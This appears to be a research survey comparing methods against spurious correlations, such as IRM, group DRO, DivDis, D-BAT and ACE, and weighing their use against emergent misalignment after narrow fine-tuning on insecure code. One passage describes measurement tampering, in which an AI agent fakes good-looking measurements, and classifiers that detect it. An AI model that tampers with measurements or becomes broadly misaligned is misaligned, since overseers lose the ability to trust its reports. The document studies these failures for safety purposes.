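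The theorem applies only in part to fine-tuned language models, even though they have far more parameters than examples. Many wordings of an answer are acceptable, so the loss on free text stays well above zero unless the model memorises the examples, and a high loss makes the bound loose. However, Schreiber and Goldstein followed models through fine-tuning and found that emergent misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. By then the loss has fallen about as far as it will, so the penalty is least likely to distinguish one rule from another.

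In the linear experiments, unmodified IRMv1 with the most different pair of environments had an average error of 0.49, though this varied a lot between runs, while the best repair with the most similar pair had an error of 1.01. This suggests that for a developer with one narrow dataset, finding a second environment that really differs in persona probably matters more than the choice of penalty.

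## How invariance and robust-training methods have fared in classification

Methods from research on spurious correlations were designed for classification, so borrowing them makes sense only if they work there. Their record is mixed. Some raise accuracy by tens of percentage points when a developer knows the spurious feature or has built environments that expose it. On broader collections of images and text, ordinary training has usually done just as well, and researchers disagree about whether the problem lies in the methods or the tests.

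### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a method for data in which someone has recorded the group of every training example. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of the group on which the model does worst,

max over *g* of *R*(*f*, *g*),

where *R*(*f*, *g*) is the average loss of the model *f* on group *g*. In the waterbird photographs, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so they hardly matter under ERM. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each change to the network by the weight of the example's group. Training therefore concentrates on waterbirds on land until the network does about as well on them as on the other birds.

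Sagawa and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds and two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and fewer than 1% of the training pictures show blond men. MultiNLI is a natural language inference dataset, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never", so negation is a spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples, in per cent, with ERM before the slash and group DRO after it.

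| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly on the other two. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group, and a model with zero loss everywhere is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Such a network can memorise the 56 exceptions and still use the background to classify new birds.

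Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues applied it by either stopping training early or raising the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds, so the networks could no longer classify every training example correctly. ERM then kept average accuracy high but did poorly on the rare group, while group DRO did better on the rare group with slightly lower average accuracy.

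A simpler remedy is to sample every group equally often. After a wider search for good settings, this reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

These gains are large, but they depend on knowing the spurious feature in advance and having at least a few examples that break the correlation. They were also measured on data with one prominent shortcut. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) criticises most work in the field for assuming that there is only one, and notes that Waterbirds tests only whether a method can ignore the background.

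### DomainBed

Developers often know where their data came from but not which feature is spurious. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested methods for this situation under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the held-out one. With nine algorithms, 20 random settings for each and three repetitions of the whole study, they trained 45,900 networks.

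Every method has settings to choose, such as the weight λ of IRM's penalty, and earlier papers often did not explain how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and they compared three rules. The first holds out a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on that data. The second holds out whole training environments in turn. The third picks the settings that do best on data from the test environment. They don't consider the third rule a valid way to compare methods because it uses labels from the test environment.

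| How the settings were chosen | All datasets: ERM | All datasets: IRM | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Held-out training environments | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any rule. Group DRO, with environments as its groups, averaged 65.5% under the first rule in the table, compared with 67.0% for ERM. It had more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it did not help here, where the groups did not isolate a spurious feature.

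ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They do not rule out that other methods would improve with the same care.

IRM has one clear win in the table, on the coloured digits that its inventors designed, and only when its settings were chosen using labels from the test environment. In the training environments, colour can predict the label better than the digit's shape does, so a network that uses colour scores higher on held-out training examples. Choosing settings by that score tends to discard the ones that make IRM ignore colour. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even when test-environment labels guided the choice, so a poor selection rule can't fully explain IRM's results.

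The published version of DomainBed covers fourteen algorithms. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still credits it with showing that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that even DomainBed's protocol may leak information about the test environment through the range of settings researchers choose to search.

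### From synthetic to natural bias

Text classification is closer to the case of language models. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on natural language inference in three increasingly realistic settings. The first used an artificial dataset with an artificial bias, the second added an artificial bias to real sentence pairs, and the third used real pairs with biases already in the data.

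In the realistic settings, IRM was only slightly better than ERM. The networks had trouble learning the complex features they needed to use instead of the bias. The results also varied with the random seed, dataset size, the number of examples containing the bias, and how strongly the bias predicted the label. A developer with a new dataset cannot count on all of these being favourable.

The choice of environments also mattered. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), Dranker's group saw little benefit when they used the natural genres of MultiNLI as environments, and more when they built environments that differed in a known bias. Genres do not necessarily differ in a bias such as how often "never" signals a contradiction.

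### The case against the benchmarks

ERM may succeed on DomainBed because methods against spurious correlations don't work, or because the test environments contain no harmful spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*

Their argument starts from a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers train many different models on the same data and plot each model's accuracy in the test domain against its accuracy on held-out training-domain data. On most benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, so the models that do best at home also do best elsewhere. More exactly, there are numbers *a* and ε such that

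|probit(*A*_train) − *a* · probit(*A*_test)| ≤ ε

for every model, where *A* is accuracy, ε is small, and the probit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line rises if *a* is positive and falls if *a* is negative.

Many researchers took the rising line as a sign that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice, but it may reflect the choice of test domain more than the rarity of the problem. Suppose that a classifier using an animal's shape is right 80% of the time everywhere, and that one using the background is right 90% of the time in training. If the background classifier is still right 85% of the time in the test domain, it is more accurate in both domains, and a method that makes a classifier ignore the background will lower accuracy in both. If it is right only 30% of the time in the test domain, the shape classifier is more accurate there. Ignoring the background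 can improve test accuracy only in a domain like the second, where the background is less reliable than shape.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) had already identified such a condition. A test is informative if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a test to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that benchmarks meeting them have no strong rising line. Most of the leading benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues checked had one.

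Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays partly by the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis. The model would miss the patients who had not yet been treated. A test set from another hospital would not expose this if treated patients there also have tubes.

Later work supports the idea that results depend on the kind of shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that the methods do well when the spurious signal has few dimensions and changes strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, and less well on the subtle, many-sided shifts of DomainBed. Even on coloured digits, however, IRM did only slightly better than ERM in the paper's experiments, reaching 72% against 69% with 500 training examples and 91% against 90% with 2,000.

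Some methods fail even on a suitable benchmark. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), several older methods did worse than ERM on these same three datasets. These methods train the network to represent inputs from different environments similarly, which can match backgrounds or colours instead of the relevant features.

The defence therefore weakens DomainBed's evidence against the methods but supplies little evidence for them. It also exposes a problem with choosing settings. If higher accuracy in the training domain comes with lower accuracy in the test domain, picking the model that scores best on training-domain data means picking one that relies on the shortcut. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) make this point in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. They add that researchers can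 overlook such trade-offs, and that many benchmarks nevertheless recommend selecting models by training-domain performance. Invariance methods are thus hardest to tune without test-domain labels on the tests where they could help most.

### Failures hidden by averages

Models that are more accurate in the training domain can also be more accurate on an out-of-distribution benchmark overall, yet less accurate on many of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such examples with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model got right. An optimiser then searched for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the training domain.

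On chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not seen, the correlation between performance on familiar data and performance on the new images was 0.86 across all 71,433 images. On a subset of 55,000 of them (77%), it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on most of the new images. The table gives the largest subsets found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

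| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 77% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 47% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different styles) | 3,929 | 6% |

Searching for subsets with a negative correlation could turn some up by chance, so the researchers measured the correlations again on models not used in the search. The correlation was still negative, though weaker when these models had different architectures from those used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong, so the method had not simply selected difficult or mislabelled images.

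The evidence that spurious features cause the falling lines is less direct. In the wildlife data, the chosen pictures include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out show centred animals in daylight, which is consistent with a shortcut. In the X-ray data, one group of lung conditions was somewhat more common in the chosen subset (68% against 61%), but no one has identified the spurious feature. The experiment compared architectures and settings, not training methods, so it doesn't establish that IRM or group DRO would do better on these subsets. Only 6% of the pictures in PACS qualify, which suggests that some of DomainBed contains little for these methods to fix.

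### IRM on text, with the shortcut under control

Grunenwald's group worked with text and built the spurious correlations themselves, so that they knew how each one arose. They distinguish three mechanisms. In a label-generated shortcut, the label produces the clue, which the group imitated by inserting a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". In confounding, a hidden factor influences both the label and the inserted word. In selection bias, neither the label nor the clue influences the other, but whoever collected the data kept more of the examples in which they agree. For film descriptions, the clue for selection bias was text length.

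The clue predicted the label in both training environments, but more reliably in one than in the other. For label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, it agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers completely reversed this relationship in the test domain. They froze the weights of DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained a single layer on top. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with ERM before the slash and IRMv1 after it.

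| Mechanism | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 12 / 67 | 42 / 80 | 15 / 73 |
| Confounding | 50 / 64 | 24 / 70 | 62 / 69 |
| Selection bias | 54 / 72 | 76 / 84 | 21 / 70 |

IRM did better in all nine comparisons, by 7 to 58 points. It was 2 to 12 points less accurate on ordinary data from the training environments, where the clue was still useful.

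Grunenwald and colleagues also measured how much variation between environments IRM needs. For the label-generated and selection shortcuts, they kept the average strength of the clue at 85% and varied the gap between environments. With no gap, IRM reduces to ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start ignoring the clue, and larger gaps generally helped more. These results are more encouraging than Dranker's, but they concern a single artificial clue and a model with only one trainable layer.

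IRM did not always beat ERM. When the researchers searched for a good penalty weight, testing several strengths of the correlation, ERM did better under confounding on all three datasets, at every level of label noise and for every weight. At the weight they chose, λ = 100, ERM led by 2 to 5 points. The paper nevertheless states that all versions of IRM consistently beat ERM, so IRM's reported advantage under confounding is doubtful. On news topics, when the clue was generated from the label and no labels were wrong, ERM reached 81% and IRM with λ = 100 reached only 73%. IRM did better there once the researchers had added enough wrong labels to make the articles' real content less reliable.

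They chose λ = 100 because it gave good accuracy in the test domain. Choosing it this way uses test-domain labels, as DomainBed's most permissive model-selection rule does. For label-generated clues with noisy labels, the choice mattered little, since all four values of λ they tried gave large gains.

It mattered more in a realistic test with actors' names. The researchers inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. ERM's accuracy was 87% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57% when it did not. With λ = 100, IRM scored 73% and 67%, so it depended much less on the name, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. With λ = 10, IRM kept its overall accuracy but removed only about a fifth of the sensitivity to misleading names. A persona is more like an actor's name than like "moon" or "sun" in the book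 reviews, because it already has relevant associations from pre-training.

One test of IRM used biographies, in which gender and profession are already correlated. The researchers resampled the data so that gender matched the typical one for the profession 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test domain. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where a classifier is more likely to rely on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM improved accuracy by 39 points but reached only 47%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced test.

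### How narrow fine-tuning data compare

The successes share several conditions. The training data contain exceptions to the shortcut, or environments where its strength differs. The link between the core feature and the label stays the same. The shortcut fails badly in the test domain, and the developer has some way to choose how strongly to apply the method.

Narrow fine-tuning clearly meets the condition about the test domain, because the broad rule fits every training example and fails on every everyday question. The reversal is as sharp as in the coloured digits. ERM's good results on DomainBed are therefore no reason to expect it to do well here, and ordinary fine-tuning, which is a form of ERM, does produce broadly misaligned models.

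A purely harmful dataset fails the condition about exceptions. It fills only one group, so the worst-group loss equals the average loss and group DRO is the same as ERM. Mixing in everyday examples that have aligned answers adds another group, which group DRO could weight more heavily if its loss were higher. But no weighting can supply the missing exceptions, such as a coding request with an aligned answer. Memorisation, which made strong regularisation necessary for image classifiers, is probably less serious here, because brief fine-tuning on free text leaves the loss well above zero.

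For IRM, the text experiments suggest that environments may need to differ only modestly in how strongly the persona predicts the answers. Insecure code with and without an educational purpose could provide such environments, whereas natural divisions of the data by topic or source are more like the genres that helped little in the experiments by Dranker's group. None of these experiments used IRM to train all the weights of a large language model. In that setting, the penalty can be small even when the model uses the spurious feature, as Kamath and colleagues and other theorists have shown for simpler models.

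Choosing the settings may be the hardest condition to meet. Soligo and colleagues found that the narrow solution has a higher loss on bad medical advice than the broad one. A developer who compares penalty weights by their loss on held-out medical examples would therefore tend to choose the weakest penalty, or none. The developer could choose better by having a judge score each model's answers to general questions, but those scores are test-domain labels. A compromise is to interleave several kinds of everyday example, hold one kind out, and check whether the model stays aligned on it. This is DomainBed's rule of holding out whole environments, and IRM still performed poorly on the coloured digits when its settings were chosen that way.

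## Methods that need no labels from the test domain

A method can be trained without test-domain labels, but the developer may still need them to choose its settings, as happened with IRM on the coloured digits. The table therefore lists the two needs separately. Its last column gives the outcome under complete correlation, where core and spurious features agree on every training example.

| Method | Used in training | Used to choose settings or a final model | Under complete correlation |
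|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training set alone | Held-out training examples | Learns whichever rule is easier |
| Reweighting by errors | Training set alone | Group labels on a validation set | Has no exceptions to reweight |
| Environment inference | Training set alone | Group labels, or data with a similar shift | Finds no useful second environment |
| IRM and V-REx | Environment labels | Held-out environments or test-domain labels | Accept both rules |
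| Group DRO | Group labels | Group labels on a validation set | Lacks the groups that matter |
| Disagreeing predictors | Unlabelled test-domain inputs | A few test-domain labels, or a person's inspection | Can learn both rules |
| Training on labelled exceptions | Test-domain labels | Test-domain labels | Can learn the intended rule |

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

A network trained briefly on the waterbird photographs learns to use the background before it learns the exceptions, so the photographs it misclassifies are roughly the exceptions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) builds a two-step method on this observation.

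1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of steps, and collect the set *E* of training examples that it classifies wrongly.
2. Train a second network on all the data, counting each example in *E* λ times.

The second network minimises

λ · Σ_{*i* in *E*} ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + Σ_{*i* not in *E*} ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Training of the first network has to stop early because a fully trained network could fit every example and leave *E* empty. On Waterbirds, *E* contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19% of *E* and 1.2% of the training set. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious feature.

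| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice performs nearly as well as group DRO without group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set that had those labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a validation set of 119 pictures was enough, though half as many gave only 76.0%. But to label even 119 pictures by group, a developer must already know that the background matters. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) likewise criticize methods of this kind in general for relying on validation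 sets with assumptions that are unrealistic in practice.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train the two networks side by side and make the first one deliberately worse. Its loss is

(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

where *p* is the probability that it gives the correct label and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log *p*, this multiplies an example's effect on the weights by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.5, an easy example with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its effect and a hard one with *p* = 0.04 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

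*W* = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B is the biased network's ordinary loss on the example and ℓ_D is the second network's own. An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets 0.1. On digits whose colour fitted the label in 99.5% of the training examples, this raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35% to 63%.

Nam and colleagues also found that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. When digit and colour matched in 99% of the examples, a network trained to identify the digit got 50% right on balanced data, but a network trained to identify the colour ignored the digit and got 99.97% right.

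Fine-tuning a chat model breaks both assumptions behind these methods. In a purely harmful dataset, every example fits the broad rule, so the examples with the highest loss are only unusual pieces of code. Interleaving everyday examples would add exceptions, but the chat model already gives aligned answers to everyday prompts before fine-tuning. Its largest errors would probably be on the harmful examples, so reweighting would strengthen the harmful part of the data. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, so a briefly trained first model would not yet have learned the rule that its mistakes are supposed to expose.

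The methods are better suited to data in which an unwanted trait is common but not universal. If a few of the divisor conversations had shown the assistant pointing out a user's mistake, a model that always agreed would have a high loss on exactly those conversations.

### Inferring environments

A biased model's errors can also supply the environments that IRM needs. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) does this in three steps.

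1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the resulting environments with IRM or group DRO.

The second step is to search for the division of the data that makes the reference model's predictions least stable. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, this division puts the examples in which that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. On Waterbirds, the method put most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in the same environment. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true group labels. On the coloured digits, the inferred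 environments worked slightly better than the ones IRM's inventors designed (68.4% against 65.5%), because they differ more in how well colour predicts the label.

The method depends on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in the digit data. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape predicted the label better than colour, so ERM learned shape. The method then failed because its environments exposed the errors of shape, the core feature. When they programmed the reference model to use only colour, the method worked at every noise level. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method can learn invariant features from data that isn't divided into environments without further assumptions or information.

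A biased reference model would be easy to get, because ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code produces one. But the bad persona predicts all 6,000 answers, so the environment containing the examples it gets wrong would be empty. With only one environment left, invariant risk minimization (IRM) would be the same as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

Searching the training set directly for shortcuts has the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) tests whether candidate properties of a text occur with one label more often than expected by chance, and repeats the test on held-out examples. If every example is labeled "bad", the test cannot associate any property with that label. If the developer mixes in ordinary chat, almost anything that distinguishes code from chat will pass the test, including the intended feature.

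### What the training data cannot decide

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model on the same insecure code. One wants a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise aligned. The other wants a broadly malicious model for testing safety methods. If both use the same training method, they will get the same model (apart from random variation), so at least one of them will not get the model they wanted.

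This can be made exact. Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be two rules that agree on all the training data and disagree on a fraction *r* of the test domain. For any model *f*,

P_test[*f*(*x*) ≠ *C*₁(*x*)] + P_test[*f*(*x*) ≠ *C*₂(*x*)] ≥ *r*,

because *f* cannot match both rules on an input where they differ. Its error is therefore at least *r*/2 for one of the two developers. The narrow and broad rules disagree on every everyday prompt, so *r* = 1 there, and a method that serves one developer perfectly fails the other completely.

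The inequality holds for every training objective, so reweighting or regrouping the examples cannot avoid it. Unlabelled prompts from the test domain don't identify the right rule on their own, because both developers could collect the same ones. A prior that happens to favour the right rule can resolve the ambiguity, as can selecting among several candidate models or having a person state which behaviour is wanted. Unlabelled prompts help with the selection because they show where the candidates differ.

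Real fine-tuning departs from this picture slightly, because Soligo and colleagues found that the narrow solution has a somewhat higher training loss than the broad one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a definition that allows for this. For a risk *R* on the training distribution, the near-optimal set is

𝓕_ε = {*f* : *R*(*f*) ≤ ε}.

Both solutions are candidates if ε is large enough to include the narrow one, but a developer who requires the lowest possible loss excludes it.

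### Predictors that disagree on new inputs

Lee and colleagues try to find several members of the near-optimal set and leave the choice among them until later. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. In the cow and camel example, one head might learn to recognise the animal and another the background, and the label of a single cow in the desert would show which head to keep. The heads minimise

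Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ · Σ_{*i*≠*j*} MI(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(*p*(ŷᵢ) ‖ *p*(*y*)).

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled test-domain inputs, which is zero when one head's prediction provides no information about the other's. Rewarding disagreement instead would work poorly, because a head that gave the opposite of another head's answer on every new input would still be using the same feature. The third term keeps the share of inputs that each head assigns to each label close to an expected share *p*(*y*), which prevents a head from labelling everything "cow".

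To choose a head, a developer can label the inputs on which the heads disagree most, label a random sample of inputs, or look at heat maps of the image regions that each head relies on. Using heat maps requires no test-domain labels, but it requires a person who knows which regions a head should rely on.

Lee and colleagues made the correlation in the Waterbirds training set complete by removing every exception, but kept all four groups in the unlabelled data. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 36.0% for the better of two networks trained independently. It did better with 4 labelled test-domain examples than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. On the joined images of digits and vehicles, ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than guessing, while DivDis got more than 75% right and needed only one label to pick the better head.

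Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the predictors one after another. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first by ERM. The second minimises its training loss plus a multiple of

*A* = −log[*p*₁(0) · *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) · *p*₂(0)],

averaged over the unlabelled inputs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two predictors give to labels 0 and 1. The bracket is the chance that they give different labels. If both are 90% sure of the same label, *A* is 1.71, and if the second becomes 90% sure of the other label, *A* falls to 0.20.

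On digits whose colour always matched the label, accuracy rose from 12% for ERM to 90% for the better D-BAT predictor. It stayed at 90% when the unlabelled images showed different digits from the test images. On the joined images with vehicles, accuracy rose from 50% to 73% with unlabelled cars and trucks, but only to 58% with other pictures such as frogs and cats. Unlabelled inputs that only resemble the test domain can therefore help, but less reliably.

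Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that D-BAT and DivDis are both fragile. D-BAT works best when the spurious feature gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled input, and DivDis works best when it does so on half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other proportions. Accuracy also depended on the choice of network and pre-training, with the best choice 10 to 20 percentage points ahead of the second best. The best network varied with the unlabelled data.

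Adding more predictors did not help. Worst-group accuracy on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds was 57.1% with two predictors and with five, using D-BAT and the second-best network. Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement guarantees very little. For 100 test inputs with two possible labels, there can be 199 predictors such that any two agree on at most half the inputs and none is right on more than half. When the methods find the intended rule with two predictors, the prior must have made it one of the first alternatives training reaches.

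### ACE

Daniels and colleagues designed ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) so that the developer would not have to know exactly how often the rules disagree on the unlabelled data. They call this frequency the mix rate, and it is the *r* in the inequality above. ACE needs only a lower bound, *r̄*. With two heads and the labels 0 and 1, training works as follows.

1. Train both heads on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
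2. For each unlabelled input *x*, compute *p*₁(0|*x*) · *p*₂(1|*x*), the probability that the first head gives 0 and the second gives 1, and do the same for the reverse.
3. For each direction of disagreement, pick the *k* inputs with the highest probability. If both directions are equally common, *k* is half of *r̄* times the number of unlabelled inputs.
4. Treat these disagreements as if they were correct labels and train the heads to be more confident in them.
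5. Repeat the selection with the updated heads.

If *T*₀₁ and *T*₁₀ are the two sets of selected inputs, the part of the loss that uses unlabelled data is

(1/*k*) · Σ_{*x* in *T*₀₁} [−log *p*₁(0|*x*) − log *p*₂(1|*x*)] + (1/*k*) · Σ_{*x* in *T*₁₀} [−log *p*₁(1|*x*) − log *p*₂(0|*x*)].

A weight sets how much this counts relative to the training loss. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and *r̄* = 0.1, the method picks 50 inputs in each direction and does not push the predictors apart on the other 900. D-BAT pushes them apart on every input, including those on which both rules should agree. Daniels and colleagues raise *r̄* gradually from zero during training, which helped most when the lower bound was too high.

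Daniels and colleagues prove that a pair of heads matching the two true rules has the lowest loss as long as *r̄* does not exceed the true frequency in either direction. With DivDis, that pair has the lowest loss only if the two rules are statistically independent on the unlabelled data, and with D-BAT only if they always disagree. But the guarantee is weak, because other pairs of heads may have an equally low loss. They point out that even ERM satisfies it.

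Their main test used six datasets with complete correlations, including versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, at mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE with *r̄* = 0.1 was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 but became less accurate as the rate rose. ACE with *r̄* = 0.5 was the best at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, in line with the theory. The researchers used test labels to match heads to rules, so the results measure only whether the intended rule was among the candidates. A developer would still have to recognise which candidate it was.

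On ordinary Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete, worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with *r̄* = 0.5, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ERM and 33.1% for D-BAT. The gap between ACE and DivDis is smaller than DivDis's variation between runs.

ACE has a clearer advantage in the choice of settings. The sum of its labelled and unlabelled losses on held-out data tracked test accuracy almost perfectly, so a developer can tune it without test-domain labels. Settings with lower loss on held-out training-domain data alone tended to do worse in the test domain. The lower bound is harder to set. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying many values and keeping the highest one that does not make the held-out loss much worse, but they chose their threshold for "much worse" knowing the test results.

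They also tried ACE on measurement tampering, an AI alignment problem in which an AI agent makes a bad outcome look good by interfering with the measurements people rely on. The training data come from trusted cases in which the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated. In the untrusted cases, about 10% of the apparent successes are fake. The researchers trained two small language models, with 350 million and 1 billion parameters, to tell real successes from fake ones.

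An existing method that looks for contradictions between several measurements did best on both tasks. It scored 0.985 and 0.961, where 1 means ranking every real success above every fake one. ACE scored within 0.01 of that method on the first task and beat DivDis and two simple baselines on both, without using the untrusted measurements. ACE would be most useful against an agent careful enough to leave no contradictions between measurements.

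This experiment also shows that background knowledge can replace labels in the selection step. An agent has no reason to tamper when the outcome is really good, so the researchers trained the two heads to disagree in only one direction, with the first predicting "good" and the second "bad". They therefore knew in advance to trust the second head.

Daniels and colleagues name two basic limits of ACE. It is sensitive to the lower bound, and its heads may learn to disagree about an irrelevant feature while still fitting the training labels. In the tampering data, the untrusted cases were also harder than the trusted ones, which gave the heads more opportunities to disagree for the wrong reason.

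### What disagreement means in free text

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one benchmark often do badly on another. They advise developers to trust the benchmark most like their own problem. For narrow fine-tuning, the most similar benchmarks are those where the spurious feature is completely correlated with the label in the training data. Even these give a method more information than a purely harmful dataset does, because their training sets contain both labels.

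D-BAT fits the choice between the narrow and broad rules surprisingly well. If the first predictor is a broadly misaligned model, the second has to reproduce the insecure code while disagreeing with the first on everyday prompts, and a model that follows the narrow rule does both. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a predictor may disagree simply by recognising which inputs are not from the training set, without learning a better feature. This would be a failure in a bird classifier, but in fine-tuning, recognising that a prompt isn't about code is part of the rule the developer wants.

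DivDis fits this problem badly. On everyday prompts, the broad rule always gives bad answers and the narrow rule always gives aligned ones. Because neither output varies, the mutual information between the two heads is zero, the same as if both had learned the broad rule. And if the developer set the expected share of labels from the training data, as Lee and colleagues suggest for similar domains, the expected share of bad answers would be 100%, and the third term of the loss would penalise the narrow head without limit. ACE could be used as in the tampering experiment, with disagreement in one direction only.

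These methods treat every answer as either bad or aligned. With only two labels, a predictor that disagrees with a bad answer must give an aligned one. In free text, it could write nonsense, switch to another language or be malicious in a different way. Harmless replies can also differ. "Read a novel" and "go for a walk" are both harmless replies to "I'm bored", but they share almost no words, so a token-based measure would count them as strongly disagreeing.

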